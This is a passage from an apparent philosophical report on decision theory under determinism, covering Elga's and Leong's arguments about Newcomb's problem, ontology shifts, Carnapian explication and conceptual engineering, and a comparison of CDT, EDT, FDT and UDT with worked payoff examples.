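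His proof uses two problems in which you either raise your hand or keep it down. Let D be the proposition that certain deterministic laws hold without exception, and suppose you think D is more likely than not. Let H be the proposition that D and the state of the world at the start of 1900 together entail that you raise your hand now.

- **Betting on the laws.** You raise your hand to endorse D or keep it down to deny D, and you care only about saying something true. It seems obvious that you should raise it.
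- **Newcomb on the past.** You get a large amount M if H is true and a small amount T if you keep your hand down. You can't influence what happened in 1900, so the reasoning that supports taking two boxes says you should keep your hand down and get T.

Suppose you raise your hand. Let *a* be the probability that D is true, in which case H must also be true, and let *b* be the probability that H is true and D is false. Now suppose you keep your hand down. Let *d* be the probability that H is true, in which case D must be false, and let *f* be the probability that both are false.

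The expected payoffs in the bet on the laws are *a* for raising your hand and *d* + *f* for keeping it down. You should raise it only if

*a* > *d* + *f*

In the problem about the past, they are M(*a* + *b*) and M*d* + T. For keeping your hand down to be better however large M is compared with T, we need

*a* + *b* ≤ *d*

But *b* and *f* can't be negative, so getting both verdicts would require *a* to be greater than *d* and also no greater than *d*, which is impossible whatever the probabilities are.

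Elga also proves that if you treat both H and D as independent of what you choose, you can't think D more likely than not. So anyone who is even moderately confident of a particular deterministic theory must reject the natural idea that our choices affect neither the past nor the laws. According to *Decision-making under determinism*, the reason for wanting to hold both fixed is that we have no causal control over either, and we should not mistake evidence for influence when we compare options.

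One could respond by accepting that our choices influence the laws, allowing the past to vary, or denying that these strange cases are real decisions. *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* proposes adding impossible worlds to the usual account of counterfactuals or describing the problematic decisions with rigid designators, which are names that pick out the same thing in every possible world. Fusco's *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* (2024) treats the laws as predictors and denies that a causal decision theorist must start from the same initial probabilities when supposing acts in both problems. All of these responses revise how we thought choice worked, even if they keep much of causal decision theory. They support Leong's claim that determinism creates a real difficulty, but not his particular solution.

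### Comparable pasts and consistent worlds

Leong describes the difficulty as a conflict between two things we want from imagined worlds, the first of which is comparability. If the delivery firm compares the north road on a holiday with the south road at rush hour, it learns little about which road is better. Holding the past fixed is a simple way to make comparisons fair, since only the choice and its effects then differ.

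The other is consistency. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, Leong wants an imagined world to meet three conditions. The prediction must match the choice, box B must contain the million exactly when the predictor expected one-boxing, and each moment must follow from the previous one by the laws of physics. A world that meets them is a consistent counterfactual.

In Newcomb's problem, we can't imagine each choice while keeping both the contents of the boxes fixed and the prediction correct. If the contents stay the same, at least one imagined choice does not match the prediction. If the contents change to match the choice, the agent who takes one box has a million dollars in front of it and the agent who takes both does not. It may then seem unfair to credit the first agent with the better choice, since the two agents faced different contents.

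Leong had thought he could defend one-boxing by showing that it does not require causes to work backwards in time. In August 2022 he decided this was not enough, because he still had no reason to prefer consistency to comparability. By December he had a reason, though he did not think it conclusive. He argued that in Newcomb's problem we can't ignore that a different choice would go with a different prediction, so at least part of the past has to change. That already gives up the main advantage of a fixed past, and we need some other way to judge whether the worlds are comparable. He could see no good rule for changing only part of the past, so he preferred to change everything needed to make the world consistent. He accepted that this might be a mistake, but hoped it would at least be a productive one.

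A causal decision theorist would reject the first step. Dorr's worlds obey the laws and have slightly different pasts, yet Dorr defends taking both boxes, on the usual ground that this adds $1,000 either way. So consistency with the laws does not by itself favor one-boxing. If the predictor is very reliable but not infallible, a world in which you take one box and she is wrong can obey the laws. Leong's result also requires that the prediction match the choice, and the dispute over Newcomb's problem is largely about whether to keep that condition.

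Leong argues that problems with perfect predictors can be realistic, since we can easily set one up in code by giving the predictor access to the source code of the program it predicts.

### A chooser outside the universes

Suppose we have one consistent universe for each option and have decided that comparing them is fair. Leong says the agent should take the option that belongs to the best universe. He models this as a choice by an external agent who looks at the universes and picks one.

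Leong thinks the regress stops with the external agent, even though we can ask the same questions about how it chooses. We couldn't use the ordinary concept of choice inside Newcomb's problem because the contents of the boxes depended on the choice. But the predictor predicts only the agent inside the universe. The external agent's choice comes neither before nor after the prediction, and nothing in its own past matters. We can therefore imagine that several options are really open to the external agent without the same trouble.

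Leong lets Alexei choose again, but between whole universes. The ordinary concept of choice still applies in this imagined setting. Leong admits that he is still using the naive ontology, and doubts that we could remove it entirely, since our idea of a decision needs some starting point.

In the universe where the agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem, the predictor foresaw this and filled B, so the agent gets $1,000,000. In the universe where it takes both, the predictor left B empty, so it gets $1,000. The external agent prefers the first universe, and Leong concludes that we should take one box.

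The version with two transparent boxes is harder because you can see the million in B, and it seems silly to leave the other $1,000 behind. But if the predictor is perfect, the full box implies that you will take only B, so one-boxing is the actual choice and two-boxing the counterfactual one. In the consistent world where you take both, the predictor has left B empty. This contradicts what you see, but Leong takes the statement that you see a million dollars to describe only the actual world, so it does not have to hold in the others. The external agent again compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and prefers one-boxing.

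This reading makes the problem of comparability especially clear. The agents in the two worlds are no longer making the same decision, because one is looking at a full box and the other at an empty one. The reading also gives odd advice if you find B empty. You are then going to take both boxes, but the universe where you take one contains a million dollars, so the external agent still prefers it, which doesn't help you get the million.

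Leong explicitly leaves aside how to construct the universes. In Newcomb's problem, we can get most of what we need from the description of the predictor, but we rarely have such a description in real life. Requiring only consistency leaves far too many possibilities. In one consistent universe, you take both boxes and inherited a fortune last year, and in another, you take one box and did not. An external agent comparing these two would recommend taking both boxes. We need a reason to exclude the inheritance from the comparison while including the predictor's response, which is the question about comparability again.

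An example Dorr takes from Frank Jackson shows that the gap also matters in ordinary decisions. You are standing at a tenth-floor window above concrete. It is natural to say that if you had jumped, you would have been killed. But because you are not suicidal, it can also be natural to say that you would have jumped only if someone had put up a safety net. Both imagined pasts might be consistent with the laws, but when deciding whether to jump, you should not assume the net is there. A rule that makes the world consistent by changing whatever would best explain your act could wrongly add the net, for the same reason that EDT can misjudge the value of picking up a $1 bill.

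Leong notes that his view resembles timeless decision theory, the predecessor of FDT, and that it leaves open which facts should vary together with the choice. He also leaves for another essay the coin toss in which a UDT agent pays $10. Leong explains why we might need to repair our concept of choice, but he provides only part of a repair.

### What to keep when a theory fails

Even if determinism leaves no room for open choices, it doesn't follow that we should keep anything like the old concept of choice. We might instead conclude that choosing well is an illusion. *Rescuing the utility function*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky on Arbital, a website explaining mathematics and AI alignment, argues against this kind of reaction, on the grounds that when we learn that something we care about is made of unfamiliar parts, we should by default go on caring about it.

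If people valued warmth for its own sake and then learned that heat is the disordered motion of particles, they might despair because there is "really" no heat, only particles moving. Or they might conclude that warm water is still warm and that they now know what warmth consists of. The physics doesn't show that only an irreducible kind of heat could be worth having. According to Yudkowsky, "there is no such thing as heat" is partly a claim about what to value, phrased as a description.

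Yudkowsky distinguishes three kinds of agent. The first is confused and wants to reconcile its feelings about warmth with its new physics. The second has erased those feelings. The third has attached them to molecular motion and still cares about warmth. The second and third are both internally consistent, so the first cannot use logic alone to decide which to become. He appeals instead to what the confused agent already finds attractive, and thinks most people would rather keep caring. He also suggests asking what you would have thought if you had grown up knowing the truth and nobody had told you to panic about it.

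This doesn't mean we should preserve every belief connected with the old concept. Suppose people had explained heat by a fluid called caloric and decided that the fluid was what made warmth good. After learning that there is no such fluid, they should go back to the feelings about warmth they had before adopting the theory and connect those to molecular motion, rather than look for the nearest substitute for caloric, which might be electricity. Similarly, someone who thought goodness was whatever God commands, and then lost their faith, could go back to the moral feelings that made the theory attractive instead of looking for something else to issue the commands.

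To apply this advice to choice, we have to decide which of our beliefs resemble warmth and which resemble caloric. Perhaps the idea that the past must be the same for every option is bad theory, and we really care about getting the better result. This would favor Leong's consistent worlds. But a causal decision theorist could say that we care about making a difference, and that the idea of influencing a prediction made yesterday is the nearest substitute for something that was never there. Yudkowsky says that we can go back to before we held an explicit theory, but not to before we had our built-in reactions. It is unclear whether our attachment to a fixed past is built in, and he leaves open how many of our explicit theories we should try to keep.

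He also discusses a more complicated case, in which people had valued the heat of fires and of chili peppers as if they were the same thing. After learning that the two are physically different, they might value both or change their minds about one. Choice may be like this. In most decisions, what your act causes is the same as what you should expect if you do it for your usual reasons, so there was little need for separate concepts. In Newcomb's problem, the two differ. We should keep caring about good choices, but that doesn't settle which concept to use.

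The concept of heat was also easier to keep than the concept of choice. Moving particles can melt ice and pass their motion from a hot object to a cold one, so we can see how they do everything we expected of heat. Nobody has yet identified anything in a deterministic world that does everything we expected of open options.

### Translating values into a new ontology

The translation between models that de Blanc had his computer search for is a precise version of this kind of rescue. It is a function φ that takes each state of the new model to a state of the old one, or to several old states with different probabilities. If U₀ is the value the agent put on old states, the value of a new state *s* is

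U₁(*s*) = Σ φ(*s′* | *s*) × U₀(*s′*)

where the sum runs over the old states *s′*. The agent values a new state at the average value of the old states it translates into.

To find a good translation, de Blanc uses the fact that the two models describe the same world. If we translate a new state into the old model, make a move there, and translate the result back, we should get roughly what the new model predicts for the same move. This should work in the other direction too, and the models should also agree about what the agent would see. He adds up the disagreements, using a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and the best pair of translations is the one with the smallest total.

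In the corridor that turns out to have five positions instead of four, the agent can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. The computer got stuck at several imperfect solutions, and the best of ten attempts gave this translation:

| Position in the new model | Position in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with probability about one half each |
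| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

This translation preserves the agent's goal but is less accurate about movement. Suppose the agent moves right from position 3 to position 4 in the new corridor. If we calculate this move through the old model, we start at old position 2 or 3, each with probability about one half, and end at old position 3 or 4. Translating back puts the agent at the right end about half the time, one step too early. This doesn't matter here, because the agent needs the translation only for its goal and can use the new model to predict the effects of its moves.

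But an agent in a deterministic world can't take that last step for granted. Both of de Blanc's models specify what happens after a move left and after a move right. The agent has the same possible moves before and after the shift, as Alexei would with his controller. De Blanc assumes that the sets of moves and sensations do not change, and leaves open what to do if the agent's motors or sensors are replaced.

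Now suppose the new model also includes the agent and the causes of its moves. For any complete starting state, it contains only one future. We can translate the agent's goal and find out how good that future is, but we have no second future to compare it with. The new model lacks the old model's relation between each option and its result. De Blanc's method translates the value of a state, so we can't use it alone to work out what would have happened if the agent had moved the other way.

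### Concepts that are sure to carry over

In later work, Wentworth and Lorell (2025, *Natural Latents*) ask which concepts are certain to survive a change of ontology. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world but explain them with different hidden variables. They ask when Alice can be sure that her hidden variable is a function of Bob's, whatever variable he uses.

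Their answer uses two conditions relating Alice's variable, Λ, to the observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. The first, mediation, is that once you know Λ, learning X₁ gives you no further information about X₂. The second, redundancy, is that you can work out Λ from either X₁ or X₂ alone. For example, you can estimate the temperature of a gas from any reasonably large chunk of it, and once you know the temperature, the detailed state of one chunk gives you almost no further information about a distant one.

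Wentworth and Lorell assume that Bob's variable also satisfies mediation, which means that all the information X₁ and X₂ share has to pass through it. If Alice's variable Λ can be read off from either part, it is shared information, so Bob's variable must contain it. They also prove that this condition is necessary for the guarantee. Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his hidden variable, so Alice's variable has to be a function of each. If the conditions hold only approximately, so does the result.

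This is more encouraging than the view that a new theory might make us discard any of our concepts. If an old theory correctly predicted two parts of the world and explained them by a variable of this kind, any new theory that explains the connection between them will contain that variable in some form. But such variables do not always exist. An exact one exists only if some quantity can be calculated from either part, and the parts are independent once we know that quantity.

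Newcomb's problem seems to contain an approximate example. Let X₁ be what the agent does, X₂ what the predictor expected, and Λ the output of the agent's decision procedure. If the procedure reliably controls the act and the predictor is right 99% of the time, we can work out the output almost perfectly from either the act or the prediction. If one-boxing and two-boxing are equally likely beforehand, seeing the prediction reduces our uncertainty about the output from 1 bit to about 0.08 bits. This gives some support to FDT's idea that the output of a function is a real feature of the situation, and one that a new ontology should preserve.

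It doesn't imply that we should imagine changing that feature when we choose. CDT and FDT agents can agree completely about how often each act goes with each prediction and still disagree about what to hold fixed. The theorem assumes that the agents agree about what they observe, but neither ever observes the result of the option not taken. A concept can therefore carry over perfectly from the old ontology to the new one without resolving the disagreement about counterfactuals.

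### Is determinism an ontological shift?

A reader of Leong's essay objected that determinism is not a central example of an ontological shift. When the coin-collecting robot learned particle physics, other things replaced the coins in its model. Determinism keeps the boxes, predictors and people, and changes only how their present state constrains their future.

The objection is right that the available tools don't fit this case well. De Blanc's translation maps old states to new ones, so it works best when only the states have changed, but determinism puts the options in doubt instead. Still, an ontology includes relations as well as things. If the ordinary concept of choice relies on a relation between one present and several possible futures, and the new picture of the world has no such relation, the concept has lost something it depended on. Even if we reserved the term "ontological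 shift" for cases like the coins, Leong's problem would remain.

The same reader suggested an alternative in which decision time differs from physical time. We start from a partial description of the world that leaves the agent's choice blank. When the agent decides, we fill in the blank everywhere the choice or a prediction of it occurs. Until then, several options are open in the sense that the description does not settle which one the agent takes, and we do not have to imagine a complete world in which the agent does something it doesn't do. This is an attractive way to understand choice from the agent's point of view, but we still have to decide what else to leave out, because a description that includes enough about the agent and the laws already determines the choice.

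A more serious weakness in Leong's argument is that determinism may not cause most of the trouble. A predictor who is right 99% of the time could exist in a world with some chance in it, and Newcomb's problem would be just as difficult. The delivery firm's program, meanwhile, is deterministic and can still compare roads without difficulty. The trouble usually arises because something else in the world depends on how the agent makes decisions. That dependence comes from being Emmy instead of Alexei, and it does not require each brain state to allow exactly one choice.

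Suzie's bet shows that determinism can cause trouble even when nobody predicts or copies the agent. But the trouble arises because her payoff depends directly on whether the past determined her act, which is true of few real decisions. The need for a repair is therefore easiest to defend for programs that others can inspect or copy. For a person choosing between tea and coffee, the old concept might contain a false assumption and still give the right answer.

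### Revising free will

A better-developed version of the repair view comes from the debate about free will. In *The Revisionist's Guide to Responsibility*, Vargas (2005) defines revisionism as the idea that some aspect of our concept of moral responsibility, or of the associated attitudes and practices, needs revision. He defends a moderate version. In *Revisionism about Free Will* (2009), he distinguishes it from both ordinary compatibilism and hard incompatibilism, which denies that we have the free will that responsibility requires.

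Vargas's position is distinctive because it separates the diagnostic question of what our concept of responsibility is like now from the prescriptive question of what it ought to be like. As the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews discussion of *Building Better Beings* explains, he thinks our present concept contains elements that conflict with determinism. A conventional compatibilist tries to show that our considered intuitions never required those elements, whereas Vargas admits that they did and recommends a concept without them.

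Leong's argument can be divided in the same way. Leong diagnoses a conflict among three beliefs in how people ordinarily think about choice, and prescribes the external agent and the consistent worlds as a way to think about it from now on. Someone could accept the diagnosis but prefer CDT's fixed past as the repair, or think that Leong has misdescribed the ordinary concept but found a useful way of making decisions. Evidence about how people think bears mainly on the diagnosis.

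Vargas also says more about what his revised concept is for. He holds that practices of praise and blame are justified when they help people become agents who recognize moral considerations and act on them. Whether they do so depends on social circumstances, so he accepts that the justification may not last. The purpose of Leong's repair is less definite, because he wants the agent to choose the best universe, but this does not settle which universes to compare.

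Some concepts do not deserve to survive a conflict with new discoveries. People kept the concept of water after learning that it was not an indivisible element, but they gave up phlogiston and witches. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews complains that Vargas shows that responsibility might be like water without showing that it is more like water than like witches. Vargas gives the example of Friedrich, who loses his faith in God but could keep a revised idea of morality. The reviewer wanted Vargas to explain why Friedrich should keep it, instead of moving on to further problems with the old idea.

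The same complaint applies to Leong, since showing that the naive concept of choice is inconsistent does not by itself give us a reason to repair it. The five-and-ten problem provides part of that reason. An agent offered a $5 bill and a $10 bill will take one of them whatever it believes about determinism, and some procedures lead it to take the $10 while others lead it to take the $5. A way to distinguish these procedures is therefore useful, but it need not resemble the ordinary concept of choice.

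## Explication and conceptual engineering applied to decision theories

A successor to the ordinary concept of choice could resemble it closely or hardly at all. Rudolf Carnap faced the same issue with probability. People call things probable without being able to say exactly what they mean, and science needed a more precise concept. Carnap therefore began *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950) by setting out his method of explication.

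### Carnap's method

The first stage is to clarify the old concept. We give examples and informal explanations until everyone knows which use of a word we have in mind. With "true", we might explain that we are interested in true statements and not in true friends. We then propose a successor with explicit rules for its use. Carnap judged successors by four criteria:

- Similarity: we can use the successor in most of the cases in which people have used the old concept, though there may be considerable differences.
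- Exactness: its rules are precise enough to give it a place in a system of scientific concepts.
- Fruitfulness: it lets us state many general truths, such as laws of nature or theorems.
- Simplicity: it is as simple as the other three criteria allow.

Temperature, for example, is a successor to warmth. A moderately heated room feels cool if you enter it from a very hot room and warm if you enter it from a cold street, but the thermometer gives the same reading both times. Physicists did not conclude that the thermometer was wrong. Temperature agrees with our sensations in most cases, and it appears in laws such as the one relating a gas's temperature to its pressure and volume.

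Carnap's other well-known example is the fish. People once used the word for almost any animal that lives in water, including whales. Zoologists replaced this concept with a narrower one, which Carnap called *piscis*, covering only cold-blooded vertebrates that live in water. They gave up some similarity to the old concept to get a more fruitful one. Animals that live in water have little else in common, so a concept covering all of them would have supported few general truths.

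Carnap thought it made little sense to ask whether an explication is right or wrong, because the old concept is too inexact to settle the matter. We can only ask whether the new concept is satisfactory, and whether it is more satisfactory than its rivals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* suggests that the rival theories of probability may be best understood as explications. Maher, in *A Conception of Inductive Logic*, says that some common objections to Carnap's theory of probability, such as that his probabilities don't exist or are arbitrary, do not apply to an explication.

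A decision theorist could reply in the same way to someone who objects that there is no world in which the delivery firm's program prints "south". Yudkowsky and Soares, who compare imagined worlds to notes on scratch paper, seem to have something like this in mind. But an explication can still be bad. For example, the agent that takes $5 instead of $10 follows precise rules, yet nobody would be satisfied with them.

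### Has the subject changed?

In 1963, the philosopher P. F. Strawson objected that Carnap's method changes the subject. A physiology textbook won't help someone who sighs that they wish they understood the human heart. Strawson thought that puzzles about ordinary concepts come from the way we use those concepts, so we have to examine that use to solve the puzzles. Similarly, someone who wonders whether they could really have taken a different job may not find the equation for FDT helpful.

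Carnap replied by comparing ordinary language to a pocketknife, which is useful for many purposes but too crude for some. A biologist who needs very thin slices of tissue uses a special cutting machine, and nobody accuses her of evading the problem of how to use a pocketknife properly. This is a good reply when people agree on what the tool should do, as they do when the task is cutting thin slices. But people who disagree about Newcomb's problem also disagree about what a good concept of choice should do there.

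More recently, philosophers have tried to say when a revised concept is still about the same thing. They work on conceptual engineering, which means assessing and improving concepts instead of only describing them. In *Fixing Language* (2018), Herman Cappelen argues that we can keep talking about the same topic, such as marriage or freedom, even if the word comes to apply to different things, as long as the change stays within certain limits. Koch, Löhr and Pinder (2023), in *Recent work in the theory of conceptual engineering*, point out that he has no account of what a topic is. This makes it hard to tell whether FDT is within the limits.

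Another approach is to ask what the old concept was for. When Sally Haslanger proposed new definitions of gender and race in 2000, she began by asking what purpose we want these concepts to serve. Michael Prinzing argued in 2017 that a revision preserves the subject if the new concept serves the old one's function. This is a promising answer to Strawson, because it permits large changes in meaning but not arbitrary ones. To apply it here, though, we would have to know the function of the concept of choice. Causal and functional decision theorists will both agree that its function is to direct us to the better option, but they will still disagree about which option is better.

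### Deutsch's dilemma

Deutsch (2020), in *Speaker's reference, stipulation, and a dilemma for conceptual engineers*, doubts that conceptual engineering is much of a method. His argument relies on the difference between what a word means in a language and what a speaker uses it to mean. If a speaker announces that "dog" will now mean cats, his followers may use it that way, but the English word will still refer to dogs. Word meanings do change, but Deutsch thinks nobody knows how to change them on purpose.

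We can easily give a meaning to a new word, or an extra technical meaning to an old one. Lawyers do this when they stipulate that an adult is anyone aged 18 or over. But philosophers have always introduced technical terms, so recommending it is nothing new. Conceptual engineers are therefore attempting either something they don't know how to do or something trivial.

Deutsch also questions Carnap's account of fish. Perhaps "fish" never applied to whales, whatever people thought, and biologists discovered this. On this view, philosophers should likewise try to discover what free action is, even if the answer surprises us. He considers the suggestion that "free action" does not clearly pick out any one thing, so we can only recommend a way to make it more precise. He replies that if it does pick something out, no recommendation can change what that is. This would suit the discovery view of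 counterfactuals, as long as our ordinary talk of what would happen if we chose differently picks out something definite.

Koch, in *There is no dilemma for conceptual engineering*, says Deutsch overlooks that a group of researchers can agree to use an old word in a better way among themselves, which is neither impossible nor trivial. Koch also thinks that larger groups can change what a word means in the language if they use it in the new way for long enough. "Madagascar" once referred to part of the African mainland, and came to refer to the island because people kept using it that way. A deliberate attempt to change a word's meaning might fail, but so might attempts to cut carbon emissions, and we don't give those up. Deutsch (2021), in *Still the same dilemma for conceptual engineers*, maintains that the dilemma survives.

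This dispute matters less for decision theory than for many other subjects. If the delivery firm's programmers write a program that follows EDT, it follows EDT whatever the English word "choice" means. The work is also not trivial just because introducing a technical term is easy. Deutsch accepts that it took insight to see that gross domestic product was worth measuring, although naming it was easy. If subjunctive dependence turns out to be useful, the credit will belong to whoever recognized the relation and showed how to find it in the world. Deutsch's argument is a greater problem for anyone who claims that FDT also reveals what people have always meant by asking what would happen if they chose differently, because a successful computer program would not establish a claim about existing usage.

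### Inconsistent concepts

Deutsch doubts that our concepts need repair, because we can use "free action" perfectly well to talk about free actions. Koch replies that a concept may work in most situations and still fail in a few. His main example comes from Kevin Scharp's *Replacing Truth* (2013).

On Scharp's account, a concept is inconsistent if the principles that make it the concept it is can't all be true. His example is the invented word "rable." Something is a rable if it is a table, and not a rable if it is red. A person who has only seen brown tables could use this word for years without difficulty, but a red table both is and is not a rable.

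Scharp thinks truth is like this. We can infer "it is true that snow is white" from "snow is white", and the reverse. But if we apply both rules to the sentence "this sentence is not true", we get a contradiction. For technical purposes, he proposes to replace truth with two concepts, each of which obeys one of the rules without exception. He thinks we can keep using the ordinary concept elsewhere.

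The ordinary concept of choice may be inconsistent too. Suppose that its rules include the following:

- If you had chosen differently, the past would have been the same.
- If you had chosen differently, the laws of nature would have been the same.

The contradiction arises only if the laws are deterministic. Determinism would then be like the red table, a fact about the world that exposes a conflict in the rules. This would explain why people can choose between tea and coffee without noticing anything wrong. Scharp's remedy would be to use two successor concepts, one that holds the past fixed and one that holds the laws fixed, much as Hartry Field thought "mass" in Newton's physics referred partly to each of two quantities.

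But it is doubtful that both are rules of the concept. Dorr rejects the first, and it would be odd to say that he doesn't know what choosing is. He seems to have the ordinary concept and an unusual belief about choice. Cappelen denies that concepts consist of such principles at all. So the conflict may lie in what most people believe about choice, as Leong describes it, and not in the concept itself.

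Either way, we have to decide what to do about the conflict. Burgess, Cappelen and Plunkett (2020), in *Conceptual Engineering and Conceptual Ethics*, list four responses to a defective concept: live with it, abandon it, improve it, or replace it for certain purposes. We can reasonably live with it when choosing between tea and coffee, but a program that has to deal with its own copies needs a better concept.

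### What each theory keeps

CDT, EDT, FDT and UDT can all be treated as candidate explications. Carnap never applied his criteria to them, and the comparison here is original to this report. It begins with four assumptions that ordinary thinking about choice seems to make: the past is the same for every option, the laws of nature hold without exception, the worlds we imagine contain no contradictions, and we control only our own bodies and whatever our movements cause.

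| Theory | Fixed past | Unbroken laws | Coherent imagined world | Control limited to one's own body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | keeps | drops | keeps | keeps |
| EDT | drops | keeps | keeps | does without control |
| FDT | drops | aims to keep | drops | drops |
| UDT | drops | aims to keep | depends on self-knowledge | drops |

The entries for CDT describe the version that uses Pearl's surgery. It leaves everything before the act unchanged, so in a deterministic world the imagined act does not follow from its causes. Dorr's version instead keeps the laws and changes the past slightly. In both versions, the imagined world contains no contradiction, because it is possible for a hand to move the other way, but it may conflict with what the agent knows about its situation. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a CDT agent facing a perfect predictor imagines worlds in which the predictor is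 wrong.

EDT does better on laws and coherence because an EDT agent considers only possibilities that it has not ruled out. If the agent is certain of a law, it remains certain when it supposes that it performs an act it gives nonzero probability. But it also supposes a different past if the act is evidence of one. EDT does not use the idea of control, since the agent only asks what it should expect.

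FDT gives up logical consistency, the most obvious requirement for a coherent world, because the agent must imagine a logically impossible output. Yudkowsky and Soares want the imagined world to respect every other constraint, including the laws of nature. It is unclear how much of the past would then have to change, since the actual past and laws together produced the actual act.

FDT also extends control beyond the agent's body, to the function the agent computes. Yudkowsky and Soares defend this by arguing that a deterministic agent can perform only one act, just as a function can have only one output for a given input. They conclude that any principled objection to controlling the function is also an objection to controlling the body, and so applies to CDT too. They are right about objections that rely on determinism. But someone might think that controlling a thing means causing it to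 be one way or another. On that view, FDT faces an objection that CDT doesn't, because deliberating causes your arm to move but does not cause a mathematical function to have the value it has.

UDT, in the form that conditions on the agent's policy, is like EDT as long as the agent is unsure which policy it follows. If the agent can work out its policy from its own code, it has to suppose something that it knows is false and that may be logically impossible. UDT also drops the feature of ordinary choice that lets us ignore situations we know we are not in.

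### The twin prisoner's dilemma

A case with two people shows how much depends on these features. An agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. They know that they reason in the same way from the same considerations, but they can't communicate. Yudkowsky and Soares give the agent these payoffs, and the twin's are the mirror image:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
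|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

As with two copies of a program, CDT agents defect, because defecting brings $1,000 more whatever the twin does. They get $1,000 each. EDT, FDT and UDT agents treat the two choices as matching, so they cooperate and get $1,000,000 each. David Lewis argued in 1979 that this is Newcomb's problem, with the twin in place of the predictor.

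Both ways of reasoning have a basis in ordinary thinking. It is natural for the agent to think that nothing she does in this room will affect what happens in the other one, and also that someone exactly like her will make the same decision she does. In most decisions nobody else's choice matches ours so closely, so we can hold both beliefs without having to choose between them.

The match can be much weaker than the 90% in the earlier example of an imperfect copy. Suppose that the twin makes the same choice as the agent with probability *q*, whichever choice that is. Cooperating is then worth

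*q* × $1,000,000

and defecting is worth

*q* × $1,000 + (1 − *q*) × $1,001,000

Cooperating is better if *q* is greater than 0.5005. At 60%, for example, cooperating is worth $600,000 and defecting is worth $401,000.

An EDT agent can get *q* from statistics about how often such pairs have matched, but an FDT agent needs to know why they matched. If they matched because they reason alike, she should imagine the other person's choice changing with hers. If they matched only because they grew up in the same friendly town, she should ignore the correlation, as in the smoking lesion problem. Real people probably match for both reasons, and FDT has no general rule for separating them. Demski and Garrabrant mention the idea that you have complete "logical control" over an exact copy and that this control falls off sharply as the resemblance weakens, but they ask how this is supposed to work.

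### The high/low card game

Demski and Garrabrant also describe a game that separates UDT from CDT and EDT. Alice and Bob play it only once. Alice draws a card at random, either High or Low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states the probability *p* that her card is high. Alice loses *p*² dollars, so she wants *p* to be as small as possible. Bob loses *p*² dollars if the card is low and (1 − *p*)² if it is high, so he does best by stating the probability he believes. He can't see Alice's face, but he is good at working out how she thinks.

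Alice draws a low card. If she shows it, Bob says *p* is zero and she loses nothing, which is the best possible result for her. CDT and EDT agents would both show the card. But Bob knows that Alice would show a low card, so if she had drawn a high one and hidden it, he would have been sure it was high, and she would have lost $1.

There are four policies Alice could follow, and we can work out what each one costs on average if Bob knows which it is.

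| Policy | Loss with a low card | Loss with a high card | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never show | 25 cents | 25 cents | 25 cents |
| Show only a low card | nothing | $1 | 50 cents |
| Show only a high card | nothing | $1 | 50 cents |
| Always show | nothing | $1 | 50 cents |

If Alice never shows her card, Bob can only say that *p* is one half, and she loses a quarter of a dollar whichever card she draws. Before the draw, she would therefore want to commit to never showing it. A UDT agent follows this policy without having committed to it, and so does an FDT agent in the version of FDT that ranks policies.

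Alice's choice seems strange if we look only at the card in her hand. She accepts a sure loss of 25 cents, when she could lose nothing, for the sake of a card she did not draw. People make similar choices. A government spokesman may refuse to comment on any rumor about secret operations, even a false one, because if he denied the false rumors, his silence about the others would confirm them. We don't usually think he is confused about which rumor he has been asked about. Demski and Garrabrant wonder whether people implicitly use something like UDT in such situations.

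They also describe the main limit of UDT, which makes sense only if the agent's earlier self could foresee every situation, as Alice can with two cards. A real agent sometimes thinks of new possibilities, and its earlier self can't have had a policy for those.

### The theories by Carnap's criteria

The next table grades the theories by Carnap's four criteria. The grades for similarity come from the four features above.

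| Theory | Similarity | Exactness | Fruitfulness | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | high for the past and control, low for laws | high, given a causal diagram | high, but poor with predictors and copies | moderate |
| EDT | high for laws and coherence, low for the past and control | high, except for acts with probability zero | high, but poor when an act is only a symptom | high |
| FDT | low for the past, coherence and control | low until someone can say how to draw the diagram | potentially very high | low |
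| UDT | low, and the agent sets aside what it observes | high for small games, low elsewhere | high where others predict the agent's policy | simple rule, hard calculation |

Carnap asked for exact rules of use, and EDT and CDT clearly come closer to supplying them than FDT does. An EDT agent needs only probabilities. A CDT agent also needs a causal diagram, and Pearl and others have worked out how to get one from observation and experiment, though the agent still has to identify its own act in the diagram. Nobody has a comparable method for discovering which things depend on a function, so FDT's equation has an unexplained part and does not supply exact rules, even though it looks as precise as CDT's.

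EDT also does best on simplicity. FDT is more complex than CDT because it adds logical dependencies to all of CDT's ingredients. UDT is harder to grade because its rule is short, but applying it can require an enormous search. If an agent might make *n* different observations and has *k* possible acts after each, it has *kⁿ* policies to compare. The card game has four policies, but two acts and 100 possible observations give more than 10³⁰. Carnap was concerned with the simplicity of a concept and of the laws that use it, so perhaps we should count the size of the search as a practical problem rather than a lack of simplicity.

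Fruitfulness is the best reason to take FDT and UDT seriously. They give a single explanation of why an agent does better by cooperating with a copy, taking one box and keeping a secret, while a CDT agent needs a separate commitment for each. CDT also behaves badly in some cases because it holds the past fixed. In one case that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss, Death has perfectly predicted whether you will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow and will be waiting there. You are in Damascus, fleeing costs $1,000, and you value survival at $1,000,000.

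An FDT agent sees that it will die in either city and saves the $1,000. A CDT agent that expects to stay concludes that Death will be in Damascus, so Aleppo looks better, but once it expects to flee, Damascus looks better. Suppose the agent can buy a truly random coin, which Death can't predict, for $1. Using it to choose a city would give the agent a 50% chance of survival. Yudkowsky and Soares calculate that a CDT agent refuses to buy it. The agent holds Death's location fixed when it compares the cities, so it acts as though it already had at least a 50% chance of survival without the coin. Causal decision theorists have proposed ways for the agent to settle on a stable belief about what it will do, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it would still refuse the coin.

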